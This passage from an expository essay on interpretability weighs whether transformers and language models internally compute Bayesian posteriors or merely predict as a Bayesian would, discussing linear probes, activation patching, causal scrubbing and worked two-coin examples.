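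A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network has computed a posterior or uses one. For two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 and equal prior weight, each 1 adds two bits to the log odds of the 0.8 coin and each 0 subtracts two. A linear probe could therefore recover the posterior log odds exactly from a list of the tosses, even though the list contains no computed posterior.

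A network's activations may also contain information that its output does not fully reflect. Balcells and colleagues fitted separate readouts to the models' activations, and these usually predicted the source better than the models' final outputs did.

Researchers test whether a network uses a quantity by changing it and observing the effect on the output. In *activation patching*, they record activations from one history and insert them while the network processes another. Chlon and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 on binary examples, transferring only a small part of the activations, chosen because it differed between prompts with different counts. This moved the prediction 85% to 88% of the way toward the other prompt's prediction, while random changes of the same size did not move it in that direction. The model therefore used information related to the counts. But KT, Laplace's rule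 and the plug-in all use the counts, so the result doesn't show which rule the model applies to them.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) patched a transformer's internal beliefs and compared its output with an exact Bayesian's. The transformer predicted the behavior of two simple random machines that respond to each other, and linear probes recovered a separate belief about each machine. They replaced the belief about one machine with the belief from a different history, then computed what a Bayesian with the new combination of beliefs would predict. Patching reduced the KL divergence between the transformer's prediction and the Bayesian's by about 98%.

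Ehrlich and colleagues also inserted blends of the old and new beliefs, and the predictions were intermediate. This is better evidence of averaging over hypotheses than a probe can give. With the two coins, a Bayesian who gives the 0.8 coin probability $w$ predicts a one with probability $0.2+0.6w$, which changes smoothly with $w$. A plug-in predictor that uses only the more likely coin would jump from 0.2 to 0.8 as $w$ passed one half. However, Ehrlich and colleagues could not steer every process this way.

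*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models represent beliefs about the mean and spread of a normal distribution along curved surfaces, so an intervention that pushes the activations in a straight line can change more than the intended belief. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* describes a stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, which checks whether the network behaves the same when interventions preserve only the supposed belief. A network that also relied on a shortcut could pass a patching test but fail this one.

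### Is a claim about computation still a claim about prediction?

A device that only counts can match the two-coin mixture after every history, so neither criterion can distinguish it from a device that stores a posterior, though an experimenter could by examining their internal workings. Claiming that a network computes a posterior is therefore different from claiming that it predicts approximately as a Bayesian would.

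A network with accurate beliefs will predict accurately if it computes its predictions correctly from them, but a network with inaccurate beliefs can also predict accurately. Suppose two coins have biases 0.49 and 0.51, and the exact posterior gives the second coin probability 0.99. An agent that gives the second coin probability 0.01 has a belief 6.5 bits from the exact one in KL divergence, yet its next prediction is only 0.001 bits from the mixture's. Conversely, a network could compute the exact posterior and still give even odds at every step because its output didn't depend on that posterior.

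Fine-tuning may separate beliefs from predictions further. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) studies what happens to a network's learned belief state when later training needs only some of the distinctions in it.

Internal evidence helps us judge the per-step criterion mainly on improbable histories that nobody has tested, such as 100 ones in a row from a coin whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.8. If interventions showed that a network adds two bits to the log odds of the 0.8 coin each time a one appears, over a wide range of counts, we would have a reason to expect it to match the mixture after 100 ones too. An experimenter could then check by showing the network that sequence.
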